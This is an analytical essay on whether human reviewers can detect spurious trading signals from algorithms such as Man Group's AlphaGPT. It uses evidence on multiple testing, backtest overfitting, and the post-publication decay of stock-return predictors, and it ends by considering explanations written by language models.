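# Human Judgement as a Filter on Algorithmic Outputs: Can Analysts Detect Spurious Model Signals?

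## What it means to use a person as a filter, and how to measure whether it works

Human judgement acts as a filter on an algorithm when a computer searches data for patterns and a person decides which ones to use. Investment firms rely heavily on this arrangement. When they reject a pattern, it is usually because nobody can give a plausible reason why it should make money. This test is sound only if patterns with a plausible reason hold up better than patterns without one, and only if people can recognise a good reason.

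Man Numeric, the quantitative equity arm of the fund manager Man Group, works this way today. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reported that by July 2025 the firm had built AlphaGPT, an in-house system that generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on historical data. Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at the firm, described the rules in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, an interview for a newsletter on AI in finance. AlphaGPT must state a hypothesis and explain why it makes economic sense, and the hypothesis may not change once testing has begun. If a signal expected to predict gains predicts losses instead, neither AlphaGPT nor a human researcher may reverse the signal and keep it.

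Software does the first round of vetting. One agent proposes hypotheses, another turns them into Python code, and an evaluator checks the results for statistical significance, risk and economic sense, according to AI Street. People then review every step, developers read the code line by line, and an investment committee decides whether to trade clients' money on the signal. Once a signal is live, the firm compares its performance with the research results and the expected decay.

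In a July 2026 interview, published in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, said that 15 or 20 AI-devised models had come through the whole process. An earlier report, Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, put the number of approved signals at several dozen. The counts may differ because one trading model can combine several signals. Neither count comes with the number of ideas that reviewers rejected, so an outsider cannot tell how selective the review is or how good it is.

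### Why a pattern that worked stops working

A signal is a measurable quantity that a model uses to predict an outcome. For example, a model might use a company's debt relative to its sales to predict next month's return on its shares. A backtest simulates how a trading rule built on the signal would have performed in the past. Typically the rule buys the shares that score best and sells short those that score worst, betting that their prices will fall. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes in-sample performance, measured on the data used to design the rule, from out-of-sample performance, measured on other data. A rule that does well in-sample and badly out-of-sample has been fitted to chance patterns in the design data.

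Such a rule may have rested on pure chance or on a shortcut, a correlation that exists in the data but has no meaningful link to the task. Or the pattern may have been real until other traders found it and their trading removed the profit. Only chance patterns and shortcuts count as spurious signals. A reviewer who accepted a real pattern judged it correctly, even if the profit later disappeared.

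Language models have introduced a new shortcut in finance. In a commentary in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a group of students whose strategy, built on a language model, "predicted" the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly. When the class tested it on a period after the model's training data ended, it performed far worse. The training data had included accounts of the rise, and the model was mostly reproducing them. Older shortcuts come from faulty records. In *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the trading firm Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, the host Ron Minsky mentions stock splits and ticker changes among the things researchers have to correct for. A two-for-one split halves a share's price and doubles the number of shares, so uncorrected records show a 50% loss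 that no shareholder suffered. Because companies tend to split their shares when the price is high, a model trained on those records could learn that expensive shares are prone to sudden collapse, and a backtest on the same records would appear to support this.

Competition is harder to illustrate. Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, expects some datasets to become "table stakes" once everybody has them, according to The Transcript Desk. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) cites an earlier analysis of eight popular investment factors whose average annual return fell from 5.8% before publication to 2.4% after it. Competition may explain some of that fall, and luck in the earlier returns may explain some, but the two averages don't show how much each contributed. Scoring a reviewer by how the accepted signals later performed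 has the same problem.

### How a search turns up chance patterns

An old swindle, as told in The Economist's *False hope* (2015), shows the principle. A promoter e-mails 100,000 people a prediction about a share, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each week the promoter writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, about 98 people have seen ten correct predictions in a row, a record with roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising by luck. They can check every prediction they received, but they cannot see the other 99,902 recipients.

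Researchers who try many signals and keep the best can mislead themselves in the same way. They usually judge a strategy by its t-statistic, which is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. A worthless strategy has a t-statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally treat 1.96, or roughly 2, as significant. That threshold assumes a single test, and if researchers test 20 worthless strategies, one will probably pass it by chance.

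Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the best result that a researcher should expect from N independent worthless trials:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. For 10 trials the formula gives 1.57. For 1,000 trials it gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or 3.26, slightly above the exact value of 3.24. So the best of 1,000 worthless signals has an expected t-statistic of about 3.2. A single worthless signal would have about a 1 in 700 chance of producing a result that extreme.

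The same mathematics limits how many configurations a researcher can reliably test on a given history. Bailey and colleagues work with the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. They calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations is almost certain to find one that has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 but no merit. By their formula, a researcher testing 1,000 configurations needs about ten and a half years of data. These numbers apply only to independent trials; 20 near-identical variants count as little more than one. But AlphaGPT produces research ideas in minutes where a person needs days, and Man Group itself acknowledges that more testing raises the odds of bogus signals.

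Holding back some data for a second test helps less than one might think. Of 1,000 worthless signals, about 50 will pass at the 5% level in the first half of the data, and about one of those 50 will pass again in the second half, in the same direction, by luck. Arnott and colleagues give an example, a strategy chosen from thousands of possible letter combinations. It buys shares with S as the third letter of the ticker symbol and sells short those with U as the third letter. On New York Stock Exchange data it did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015. It earned nearly 6% a year overall, gained nearly 50% during the financial crisis, and needed very little trading.

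Signals can also be tested a second time in a different market. Du, Walter and Ulrich (2026), in *Cross-Market Alpha*, tested 168 price and volume signals, developed by other researchers for Chinese shares, on the large American companies in the S&P 500. In the main test, 17 of the signals added significant information beyond 153 established American factors, and those 17 had mixed results in further checks. If all 168 signals were worthless, a test with a 5% error rate would still pass about eight of them. More than eight passed, but the count can't be used to identify which of the 17 passed by luck, and this is where firms turn to a person.

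### Whether to insist on a reason

Arnott and colleagues argue that economic theory has to exclude some ideas in advance where data cannot settle the matter. Investors have about 55 years of good records on American shares, or fewer than 700 monthly observations. Physicists who suspect a fluke can run another experiment, but fund managers have to wait for new data. Even the data held back for testing is not fully fresh, because the researchers lived through that period and know when markets rose and fell.

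Arnott and colleagues give the example of a search by Chordia, Goyal and Saretto through 2.1 million trading strategies built from company accounts. Seventeen cleared very strict statistical and economic hurdles. One of them ranked companies by long-term debt issued minus redeemable preferred stock, all divided by minimum rental commitments four years in the future. Its statistical significance nearly matched the standard physicists set for discovering the Higgs boson. Arnott and colleagues dismiss all 17 as having little or no economic foundation. They may well be right, but they give no later returns for the 17, so the example doesn't test their rule.

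The protocol is stricter about timing than about theory, and requires the reason to exist before anyone looks at the results. Arnott and colleagues write that a story composed afterwards is often flimsy, and that the researcher might easily have told the opposite story if the data had pointed the other way. For example, if high debt predicts high returns, the researcher can say that investors are earning a reward for risk; if it predicts low returns, the researcher can say that investors were slow to notice the danger. Both explanations sound reasonable. Man Numeric's ban on flipping signals stops researchers from switching stories in this way.

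Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund has one of the best records in the history of investing, has traded signals without requiring an explanation for them. By 1997 more than half of the signals its researchers were discovering were ones they could not fully understand, according to a passage from Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). RealClearMarkets' *God and Renaissance Technologies' Black Box* (2010) reproduces a passage from a book by Sebastian Mallaby in which Robert Mercer, a senior figure at the firm, said that signals it had traded for fifteen years made no sense: "Otherwise someone else would have found them." The argument is serious because an explanation that persuades a reviewer at one firm will persuade reviewers at others. Requiring one may therefore remove chance patterns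 but also steer the firm towards signals that competitors will soon crowd into.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Mercer also said that a theory about the phases of Venus would need a lot of evidence, and Mallaby reported that Renaissance was more comfortable with an intuitive explanation because it lowered the risk of fitting noise. Robert Frey, also of Renaissance, went further and said that a pattern had to be more than statistically valid. Differences in data also explain part of the disagreement. Arnott and colleagues complain that data are scarce, but they exempt tick data, the record of individual trades and quotes, and a firm that trades quickly and often can learn from live results within months. Collier contrasts Man Group, which holds positions for days, weeks or months, with high-frequency traders whose models are inscrutable. Renaissance is also only one firm, famous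 because it succeeded, while funds that traded patterns they could not explain and then closed are rarely written about.

### Measuring the reviewer

Two rates describe any filter. The hit rate is the share of genuine signals the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spurious signals the reviewer accepts. Either rate is easy to perfect if the other is ignored. As Arnott and colleagues remark, a firm can eliminate every false strategy by rejecting all strategies.

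Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much an acceptance is worth as evidence. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic:

odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the number of genuine signals for each spurious one. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves these odds unchanged. A reviewer who accepts every candidate scores 1. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, has the same result if it leads a reviewer to approve everything. (Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, has warned of "cognitive surrender" to AI outputs, as Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October 2026.) A reviewer who rejects half the candidates at random also scores 1, but this failure is harder to spot because a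 long list of rejections makes the review look rigorous.

The rule also makes the dispute about reasons more precise. Suppose that one in five ideas with a sound prior mechanism is genuine, compared with one in a hundred random combinations of items from company accounts, and that both face a test with a likelihood ratio of 16. If both pass, the idea with a mechanism has an 80% chance of being genuine and the random combination has a 14% chance. Mercer's remark about Venus follows the same logic, since a less believable idea needs stronger evidence. But a story written to fit the result doesn't change these probabilities if a fluent author can produce one as easily for a spurious signal as for a genuine one.

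Reviewers differ in discrimination, which is how well they tell genuine signals from spurious ones, and in threshold, which is how much evidence they demand before accepting a signal. A manager who tells a reviewer to be tougher raises the threshold, so the reviewer accepts a smaller share of both spurious and genuine signals. Improving discrimination takes better knowledge or better information.

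Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate signals are genuine, so the odds that a signal is genuine start at 1 to 19. A statistical test with a hurdle of 1.96 has an error rate of 5%, so it passes 47.5 of the 950 spurious signals. If the test has 80% power, meaning that it passes 80% of genuine signals, it also passes 40 of the 50 genuine ones. Its likelihood ratio is 16 (80% divided by 5%), and 46% of the signals it passes are genuine.

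Suppose a reviewer looks at these 87.5 signals and accepts 70% of the genuine ones and 40% of the spurious ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. These invented rates describe someone with real but modest skill. The reviewer keeps 28 genuine signals and 19 spurious ones, which raises the genuine share from 46% to 60%, but rejects 12 signals that would have worked.

The firm could instead have dropped the reviewer and raised the hurdle to 3. If 80% of genuine signals clear 1.96, their t-statistics centre on about 2.8, and 42% of them, or about 21, will clear 3. Only 0.27% of the worthless signals, or about 2.6, will also clear it.

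| Filter | Genuine kept | Spurious kept | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Hurdle of 1.96 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Hurdle of 1.96, then reviewer | 28 | 19 | 60% |
| Hurdle of 2.65 | 28 | 7.6 | 79% |
| Hurdle of 3 | 21 | 2.6 | 89% |
| Hurdle of 3, then reviewer | 14.7 | 1.0 | 93% |

The hurdle of 3 gives a much purer list than the reviewer does, but also a shorter one. A hurdle of 2.65 allows a fair comparison because it keeps 28 genuine signals, as the reviewer does, and it lets through fewer than half as many spurious ones. To match it while still accepting 70% of the genuine signals, the reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to 16%, giving a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. Being stricter would not be enough to achieve this. The usual model of such judgements treats the reviewer's impressions of genuine and spurious signals as two overlapping bell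 curves. Under that model, a reviewer with the original discrimination who accepted only 16% of the spurious signals would accept about 41% of the genuine ones.

The share of the final list that is genuine also depends on the share of candidates that were genuine to begin with. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are genuine, the original test yields a list that is 14% genuine, and the original reviewer raises that to 22%. A system that makes it easy to generate ideas may well lower the starting share, because the number of good ideas may not grow as fast as the number of candidates.

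Measuring a real reviewer this way requires a record that firms have little reason to keep. Man Numeric follows its approved signals in live trading, but calculating either rate also requires data on the signals the reviewer rejected, so somebody has to keep tracking those on paper for years. Arnott and colleagues point out that good models which fail in testing are forgotten. A firm that doesn't track its rejected signals learns about its false alarms, slowly and at some expense, but never about its misses.

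### What the reviewer has to bring

The last row of the table, where a reviewer follows the hurdle of 3, assumes that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the test's errors. Only then do the likelihood ratios of the test and the reviewer multiply. If the reviewer accepts signals because their backtests look impressive, the review amounts to a second, less precise hurdle, because the t-statistic has already taken backtest performance into account. The same is true of a reviewer who finds a rationale convincing partly because the numbers next to it are good, though this is harder to notice. To add anything, the reviewer needs information that the test has not already used.

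Some of that information concerns the search. The t-statistic is calculated as though there had been one trial, but a reviewer who knows that the signal was the best of 400 variants can discount it. Other information concerns what the numbers represent, such as whether a figure was public on the date when the rule would have traded on it, or whether a language model's training data could have included the outcome.

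A person has an advantage over a higher hurdle in detecting shortcuts, which the worked example leaves out because all of its spurious signals arise by chance. A higher hurdle removes chance patterns efficiently but not shortcuts, which can have enormous t-statistics because the correlation really is in the data. If ten shortcuts with t-statistics around 6 are added to the candidates, the share of genuine signals among those that clear a hurdle of 3 falls from 89% to 63%. Raising the hurdle further would discard nearly all the genuine signals before it removed the shortcuts. A reviewer who recognised eight of the ten shortcuts and rejected nothing else would bring the share back to 82%. The developers who read AlphaGPT's code line by line are in a position to do this. If an error lets tomorrow's price into today's signal, the backtest will look excellent, but the error will be visible in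 the code.

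## Whether predictors with an economic explanation last longer

A reviewer who demands an economic explanation could improve on the statistical test, which does not use one. Checking this requires following signals with and without an explanation for years. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) did this for American shares in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They studied predictors, which are signals that forecast which shares will do better than others. Their human filter was peer review, in which academics examine the evidence and reasoning behind a new predictor before a journal publishes it. The three economists have revised the paper several times since first posting it in December 2022, and some of its conclusions have changed.

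### Matching published predictors with mined ones

The study started with 212 predictors that journals published between 1973 and 2016. It dropped five whose rebuilt versions earned almost nothing, five with less than nine years of later data, and 29 from papers that proposed more than two predictors, which left 173.

The rival signals involved no economic reasoning. The authors took 241 items from company accounts, plus market value, and divided one item by another, or the yearly change in one item by the earlier value of another. They allowed 65 items as denominators and removed duplicates, which left 29,315 ratios. They ranked shares by each ratio, then simulated buying the tenth of shares at one end of the ranking and selling short the tenth at the other.

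They then built a benchmark for each published predictor. If the original paper covered 1963 to 1990, they selected all ratios with t-statistics beyond 2 in those years, usually about 6,000, and averaged their returns. They scaled every strategy to earn 100 basis points (1%) a month in the original period, so a later return of 50 basis points means that half the original return remained.

In the March 2025 version, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return after the original periods ended, and the mined ratios kept 51%. The quantitative trader Samir Varma reports in *The Emperor Has No Alpha* that the figures in the December 2025 revision are 56% and about 50%. After an adjustment for exposure to the overall market, the published predictors kept 60% and the mined ratios 52%. After a further adjustment for company size, value and momentum, the mined ratios kept more than the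 published predictors. The standard errors overlap, so the data do not show a clear difference between the two groups.

It would be unfair to compare a published predictor with a t-statistic of 2 to a mined ratio with a t-statistic of 6. The authors therefore repeated the comparison using only mined ratios whose t-statistics were within 10% of the published predictor's and whose returns were within 30%. The results changed little, even when they also removed every ratio whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with the published predictor's.

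Being well known does not seem to help a predictor much either. The ratio of a company's book value to its market value, probably the best-known predictor, earned 61 basis points a month after its original sample, while 163 closely matched ratios averaged 65. Momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well, earned more than its benchmark (72 basis points against 52), but company size earned less (15 against 42), according to Varma.

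### Risk, mispricing and no explanation

Finance theory gives a reason to expect patterns explained by risk to last longer than patterns explained by investor error. Investors who learn that some shares earn more because they are riskier have no reason to compete the extra return away. But if the extra return comes from a mistake investors make, traders who read about the mistake can exploit it until it disappears. Some practitioners have built this reasoning into their rules. A commentary on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers describes a checklist that favoured explanations based on risk, and allowed explanations based on investor error only where something stopped sophisticated investors from correcting the error.

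To test the idea, Chen and colleagues read the original papers, picked out the passage that summed up each argument, and sorted the 173 predictors by explanation. They classed 34 as risk. Tuzel, for example, argued that companies with large real-estate holdings are more vulnerable to bad economic shocks and must therefore offer higher returns. The researchers classed 105 as mispricing, including one from a paper arguing that the market ignores much of the information in share buyback announcements. The remaining 34 were agnostic, meaning that the original paper gave no explanation or argued for both risk and mispricing. Banz, for example, reported that small companies outperform large ones but wrote that it was "not at all clear why".

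One of the regressions in the March 2025 version gives these results:

| Explanation in the paper | Predictors | Return kept | Extra loss compared with agnostic (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 34 | 67% | n/a |
| Mispricing | 105 | 54% | 13 points (8) |
| Risk | 34 | 34% | 33 points (17) |

The ranking is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the standard errors are large. With a standard error of 17 points, the true gap between risk and agnostic predictors could be anything from zero to about 66 points. Compared with all the other groups together, the risk group lost an extra 23 points, with a standard error of 15, which could easily be luck. The evidence that risk-based predictors lose returns at all is much stronger, since the hypothesis that they hold steady is rejected at the 0.1% level.

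In this sample, predictors with more rigorous mathematical models had worse later returns. Only 24 of the 173 predictors came with a formal model, and just six of those had a model whose numbers the researchers had fitted to real data. Tuzel's real-estate predictor, which had one of the most elaborate models, earned 8 basis points a month between 2005 and 2023. Six predictors are too few to show that modelling does harm in general. The evidence favours the theory more when risk is measured with the five-factor model that Fama and French published in 2015, because the few predictors that this model attributes mostly to risk lost only about 40% of their returns. But the model appeared after most of the predictors did, so its designers may have benefited from hindsight.

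The finding about risk-based predictors has changed between drafts. In March 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that these predictors lost 65% after publication, compared with 50% for the rest. By November 2023, they reported a 50% loss for all groups. In the March 2025 abstract, they again reported that risk-based predictors did worse, and concluded that peer review mislabels mispricing as risk. In the newest abstract, they say only that the similarity between published and mined predictors extends to research with risk or equilibrium foundations, and that agnostic research alone "shows signs of outperformance". The overall tie between published and mined predictors appears in every draft, but the ranking of explanations has changed too much to base a rule on.

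That caution applies to the agnostic papers too. Varma reports that they kept between 9 and 31 points more, depending on the measure, and concludes that less theory is better. The authors, however, call the advantage modest in the conclusion to the newest version, which the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2026) quotes in *Does Peer Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns*. One possible reason for the advantage is that many agnostic predictors use past share prices, which the accounting ratios leave out, and several of those predictors have done well. Journal editors may also demand stronger evidence from a paper that has no explanation, in which case the agnostic papers they accept would be unusually solid even if explanations are informative in general.

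### How much of the decay is luck

A published predictor's returns can decay because the original result was partly luck or because investors start trading on it, and peer review could have prevented only the first kind of decay. McLean and Pontiff (2016) used timing to separate the two causes. They tracked 97 published predictors between the end of the original data and publication, when few outsiders knew about them. Returns in that period were 26% lower than in the original sample, and after publication they were 58% lower. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that data mining could account for and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the research. Jacobs and Müller (2017) examined 231 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. This is consistent with American traders being the ones who exploited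 the research, but doesn't prove it.

Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, put the share due to luck lower still. They reasoned that if published returns were mostly noise, the predictors would have similar returns, but the returns vary far more than noise can explain. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average return by only 12%. This estimate depends on knowing how researchers searched for predictors. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, López de Prado and Fabozzi argued in 2026 that the rate of false discoveries cannot be worked out from reported statistics when the search that produced them is unreported.

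Researchers also disagree about whether the original results can be replicated. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 predictors and reported that 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. With a stricter threshold of 2.78, which allows for the number of tests, 82% failed. By contrast, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reported that more than 80% of predictors replicated. They used a statistical model that pools evidence across related predictors instead of judging each one alone, and found that most also worked in a new dataset covering 93 countries.

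Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a replication. Hou, Xue and Zhang limited the influence of microcaps, the tiny companies that make up a large share of listings but very little of the market's value. In a student thesis, Zhang (2022) found that removing microcaps cut the typical t-statistic from 3.82 to 2.75 within the original samples. Lists of predictors also tend to include variables for which the original papers reported no clear result. Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, checked the 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% of them again had t-statistics above 1.96. So the published calculations are mostly reproducible, but reproducing them on the original data does not rule out luck, because any chance pattern in that data will appear again.

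The timing of the decay is a better clue to its cause. Returns due to luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, whatever the year, while a change in the market should reduce returns on all predictors at about the same time. Chen and colleagues allowed for a general fall in returns after 2004, when fast internet connections had become common. They estimated that fall at 57 points (standard error 15) and the remaining loss after the original sample ended at only 3 points (standard error 13). Most of the decay therefore looks like the result of a change in the market, although the standard errors are large enough that luck could account for as much as McLean and Pontiff's 26%.

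If all 29,315 mined ratios were worthless, about 1,300 would still have t-statistics beyond 2 by chance. About 6,000 do, so luck might explain around a fifth of the benchmark. A reviewer who removed all of those flukes and nothing else would raise the share of return kept from 51% to roughly 65%. The published predictors' decay has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed an improvement even if economic explanations were fairly good at screening out flukes. The study gives better evidence against the broader claim that an explanation identifies patterns that will resist competition.

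For a firm that trades larger companies, there may be little left to detect. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, calculated the median monthly return of about 200 published predictors, in basis points:

| Period | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

"Larger" here means roughly the 3,000 biggest companies. Trading costs would wipe out the 7 basis points. The t-statistics behind that figure had a variance of 1.09, and the variance would be about 1 if every predictor were worthless. After adjusting for luck, Chen and Welch cut the best predictor's return from 66 basis points a month to 6. They believe that the predictors were real and that traders have since competed the returns away. Whether that is right or the predictors were never real, a reviewer choosing among them for large companies after 2005 would have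 had almost no signal to find.

### Mining the letters of ticker symbols

Some kinds of data mining work less well than mining company accounts. Campbell Harvey, who co-wrote the backtesting protocol, once proposed building portfolios from the letters of ticker symbols, and Chen and colleagues carried out the proposal in full. They made 26 portfolios from the first letter and 27 each from the second and third, counting a missing letter as its own group. Pairing these 80 portfolios in every possible way produced 3,160 strategies.

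The kind of data mattered much more than the strictness of the test. The strategies that passed a t-statistic of 2 earned about zero afterwards, as did the top 5%. The accounting ratios, by contrast, did respectably even under very loose screens. With a t-statistic cutoff of only 0.5, their later returns fell short of the published predictors' by a surprisingly moderate amount.

This suggests that rejecting whole datasets is a more promising job for a human reviewer than judging the explanation for each strategy. A reviewer who rules out ticker letters because they cannot affect a company's profits rejects 3,160 bad strategies at once. Human judgement had also shaped the accounting data before the mining began, because accountants and regulators had decided over many decades which facts about a company investors needed to know. But rejecting ticker letters takes no expertise, and the test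 doesn't show that people can rank datasets that all sound relevant, such as satellite images of car parks and records of card payments.

Researchers can sometimes make the same judgement statistically. In *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, Chen and Dim (2023) applied empirical Bayes to a mix of 140,000 strategies built from accounting ratios, past returns and ticker symbols, to decide how far to trust each one. If the t-statistics in a group are spread no more widely than luck would produce, the method discounts the whole group. The selected strategies performed about as well out of sample as those in top finance journals. The method works only if a group has enough members to show a pattern, so a person's view of whether the data could matter has more to add when a new dataset yields only three or four signals.

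### The model of Cochrane's Hope

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a short model. Each signal has a stable return, μ, and a temporary part, ε, that nobody can predict:

return in the original sample = μ + ε(original)

return afterwards = μ + ε(later)

A researcher keeps signals whose original return exceeds a hurdle. This favours signals with a high μ or a lucky ε, but the luck does not carry over. Data miners draw from one pool of signals and peer reviewers from another. The reviewers' signals will hold up better if, among signals with the same original return, those in the reviewers' pool have a higher average μ. The authors call this Cochrane's Hope, after the economist John Cochrane, who wrote in a textbook that understanding the economic sources of risk was the best hope of finding patterns that last.

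A simple case shows how the model works. Suppose that μ and ε both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then the share of the original return that a researcher should expect to keep is

variance of μ ÷ (variance of μ + variance of ε)

If the two variances are equal, half of the return remains, roughly as happened with the accounting ratios. If μ is zero for every signal, none of it remains, as happened with the tickers. An economic explanation helps only by directing the search to signals with a larger μ. The published predictors did no better than the mined ones, so the authors conclude that peer review did not direct the search to such signals.

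The formula does not include the number of signals, so the authors infer that the amount of mining is irrelevant in itself. They point out that the ticker search was much smaller than the accounting search and did much worse. This is compatible with the usual warning about multiple testing, which applies when someone sees only the winning signal and needs to know how many others were tried. Someone who can see the whole pool can estimate how much of its variation is luck. A bigger search may still lower the average quality of the pool, because good ideas can run out.

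The model also implies that it doesn't matter whether the explanation comes before or after the data. In *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Chen goes further and argues that under some conditions researchers do better to look at the data before theorising. Arnott and colleagues would presumably reply that a person or a language model writing afterwards can explain almost any ratio, so the pool of explained signals would be almost the same as the pool of all signals. The model allows for this because it doesn't specify how a pool comes to have a higher μ. The published data cannot settle the argument because researchers seldom report whether the explanation or the data came first.

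### From journals to an investment firm

Unlike a review inside a firm, peer review leads to publication, which may hide a real advantage of explained signals. Competitors can read about a published predictor, but nobody had published most of the mined ratios. If publication alone removed 20 or 30 points of return, equal survival would mean that the published predictors had been better to begin with, and a firm that kept its explained signals secret could expect more than 53%.

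The evidence that predictors with an economic explanation last longer is mixed. The mined ratios declined by as much as the published predictors and at a similar pace, even though they had received no publicity. Mined ratios with high enough t-statistics followed much the same path even when they had little correlation with any earlier published predictor. The authors separately estimated the additional loss after publication at 15 points, with a standard error of 12. They concede that they cannot separate the effect of publication from that of technology. A typical predictor's return over five years has a standard error of 45 basis points a month, more than half of what the average predictor earned in its original sample.

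The dataset also leaves out the papers that journals rejected, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for peer review. The mined ratios stand in for an unreviewed pool. If acceptance had a high likelihood ratio, the accepted predictors should have outperformed that pool, but they barely did. However, researchers had already discarded many ideas before submitting any to a journal, and the data do not record that earlier filtering.

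Referees work differently from investment committees. The review process takes about five years on average and involves several experts, so referees might judge better than a firm's analysts, who have less time. However, referees are deciding whether a paper is new and well supported, and they lose nothing if the returns stop. They have also usually seen the results before they read the explanation. A firm can require the explanation first, as Man Numeric does, and can ask reviewers to concentrate on faults in the data.

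Researchers' technical choices may also have weakened the published predictors. *Looking Under the Hood of Data-Mining* (2022) examined 92 predictors and the decisions behind each portfolio, such as whether to rebalance monthly or yearly. It reports that the original papers' choices added 0.23% a month in sample, compared with a random mix of choices from the literature, and that more than half of this advantage later disappeared. A good economic idea can therefore come with an inflated backtest, so reviewers have reason to ask whether the result holds under other reasonable settings.

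Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) built machine-learning strategies from a broad set of accounting signals, using only information available at the time. Their strategies made money, but significantly less than those in earlier studies, which had used published predictors. The gap may reflect hindsight more than human judgement in choosing predictors, because the earlier studies tested those predictors on years before anyone had discovered them. An investor at the time could not have chosen the same list.

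All of this evidence is also limited to journal research published by 2016 and to strategies that use one predictor at a time. Chen and colleagues warn that research practices have changed since then, as more economists have taken up machine learning.

### Backtested products after launch

Investors also filter signals when they decide which new products to buy. An index provider or bank typically launches a product with an attractive backtest and a reason why the strategy should work. In *Joined at the Hip* (2012), the fund company Vanguard studied indexes that American exchange-traded funds track. It found that 87% of the indexes had beaten the broad American stock market in the backtested years before launch, compared with 51% after launch.

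Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

A good backtest and a sales pitch were enough to get many disappointing products to market. The figures are weaker evidence on whether buyers can recognise a bad explanation, because neither study tracks the products that investors turned down, and some of the decline must come from competition or from launching a strategy just after its best years. The result on complexity is more useful to a reviewer, who can count a strategy's rules and adjustments without judging whether its explanation is true.

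### Good signals that a demand for explanations would reject

A rule that requires an economic explanation can also reject signals that work. Among the 173 published predictors, a rule that accepted either a risk or a mispricing explanation would have removed the 34 agnostic ones, which kept more of their return than any other group. A rule that accepted only risk explanations would have removed 139.

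Among the mined ratios, share issuance divided by capital expenditure is an odd quantity, with no obvious reason to divide one by the other. Yet companies with low values outperformed those with high values by 94 basis points a month between 1963 and 1990, and by 100 between 1991 and 2023. Retained earnings divided by market value sounds much more plausible, since it compares the profits a company has kept with the price of its shares. It earned 138 basis points a month between 1964 and 1989, but slightly below zero from then through 2023. A reviewer choosing between the two by plausibility would probably have picked the wrong one, though two hand-picked ratios don't establish a general rule.

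Chen and colleagues also asked what a data miner could have found in 1980, using only returns from 1963 to 1980. They ranked the items by their average t-statistic across all 65 denominators. The top 20 included growth in assets, inventories and debt. On average, these signals kept their full return between 1981 and 2004, but less than half of it after that. An analyst in 1980 might have thought of a reason for some of them, but the paper that Chen and colleagues cite on accruals did not appear until 1996, the one on inventory growth until 2002, and the one on investment until 2004.

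## When a machine writes the economic explanation

An economic explanation helps a reviewer only if genuine signals are easier to explain than spurious ones. That was plausible when analysts had to think of the explanations themselves, because an analyst who saw no reason for a strange ratio to predict returns might give up on it. But a language model can write a respectable explanation for almost any ratio.

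The likelihood ratio of an explanation then falls towards 1. In the earlier example, 46% of the signals that passed the hurdle of 1.96 were genuine. If analysts can explain 60% of the genuine signals and 20% of the spurious ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and 72% of the explained signals are genuine. If a language model can explain 98% of the genuine signals and 95% of the spurious ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, and the genuine share stays at 46%. These rates are invented, but any explainer that rarely fails would give a similar result.

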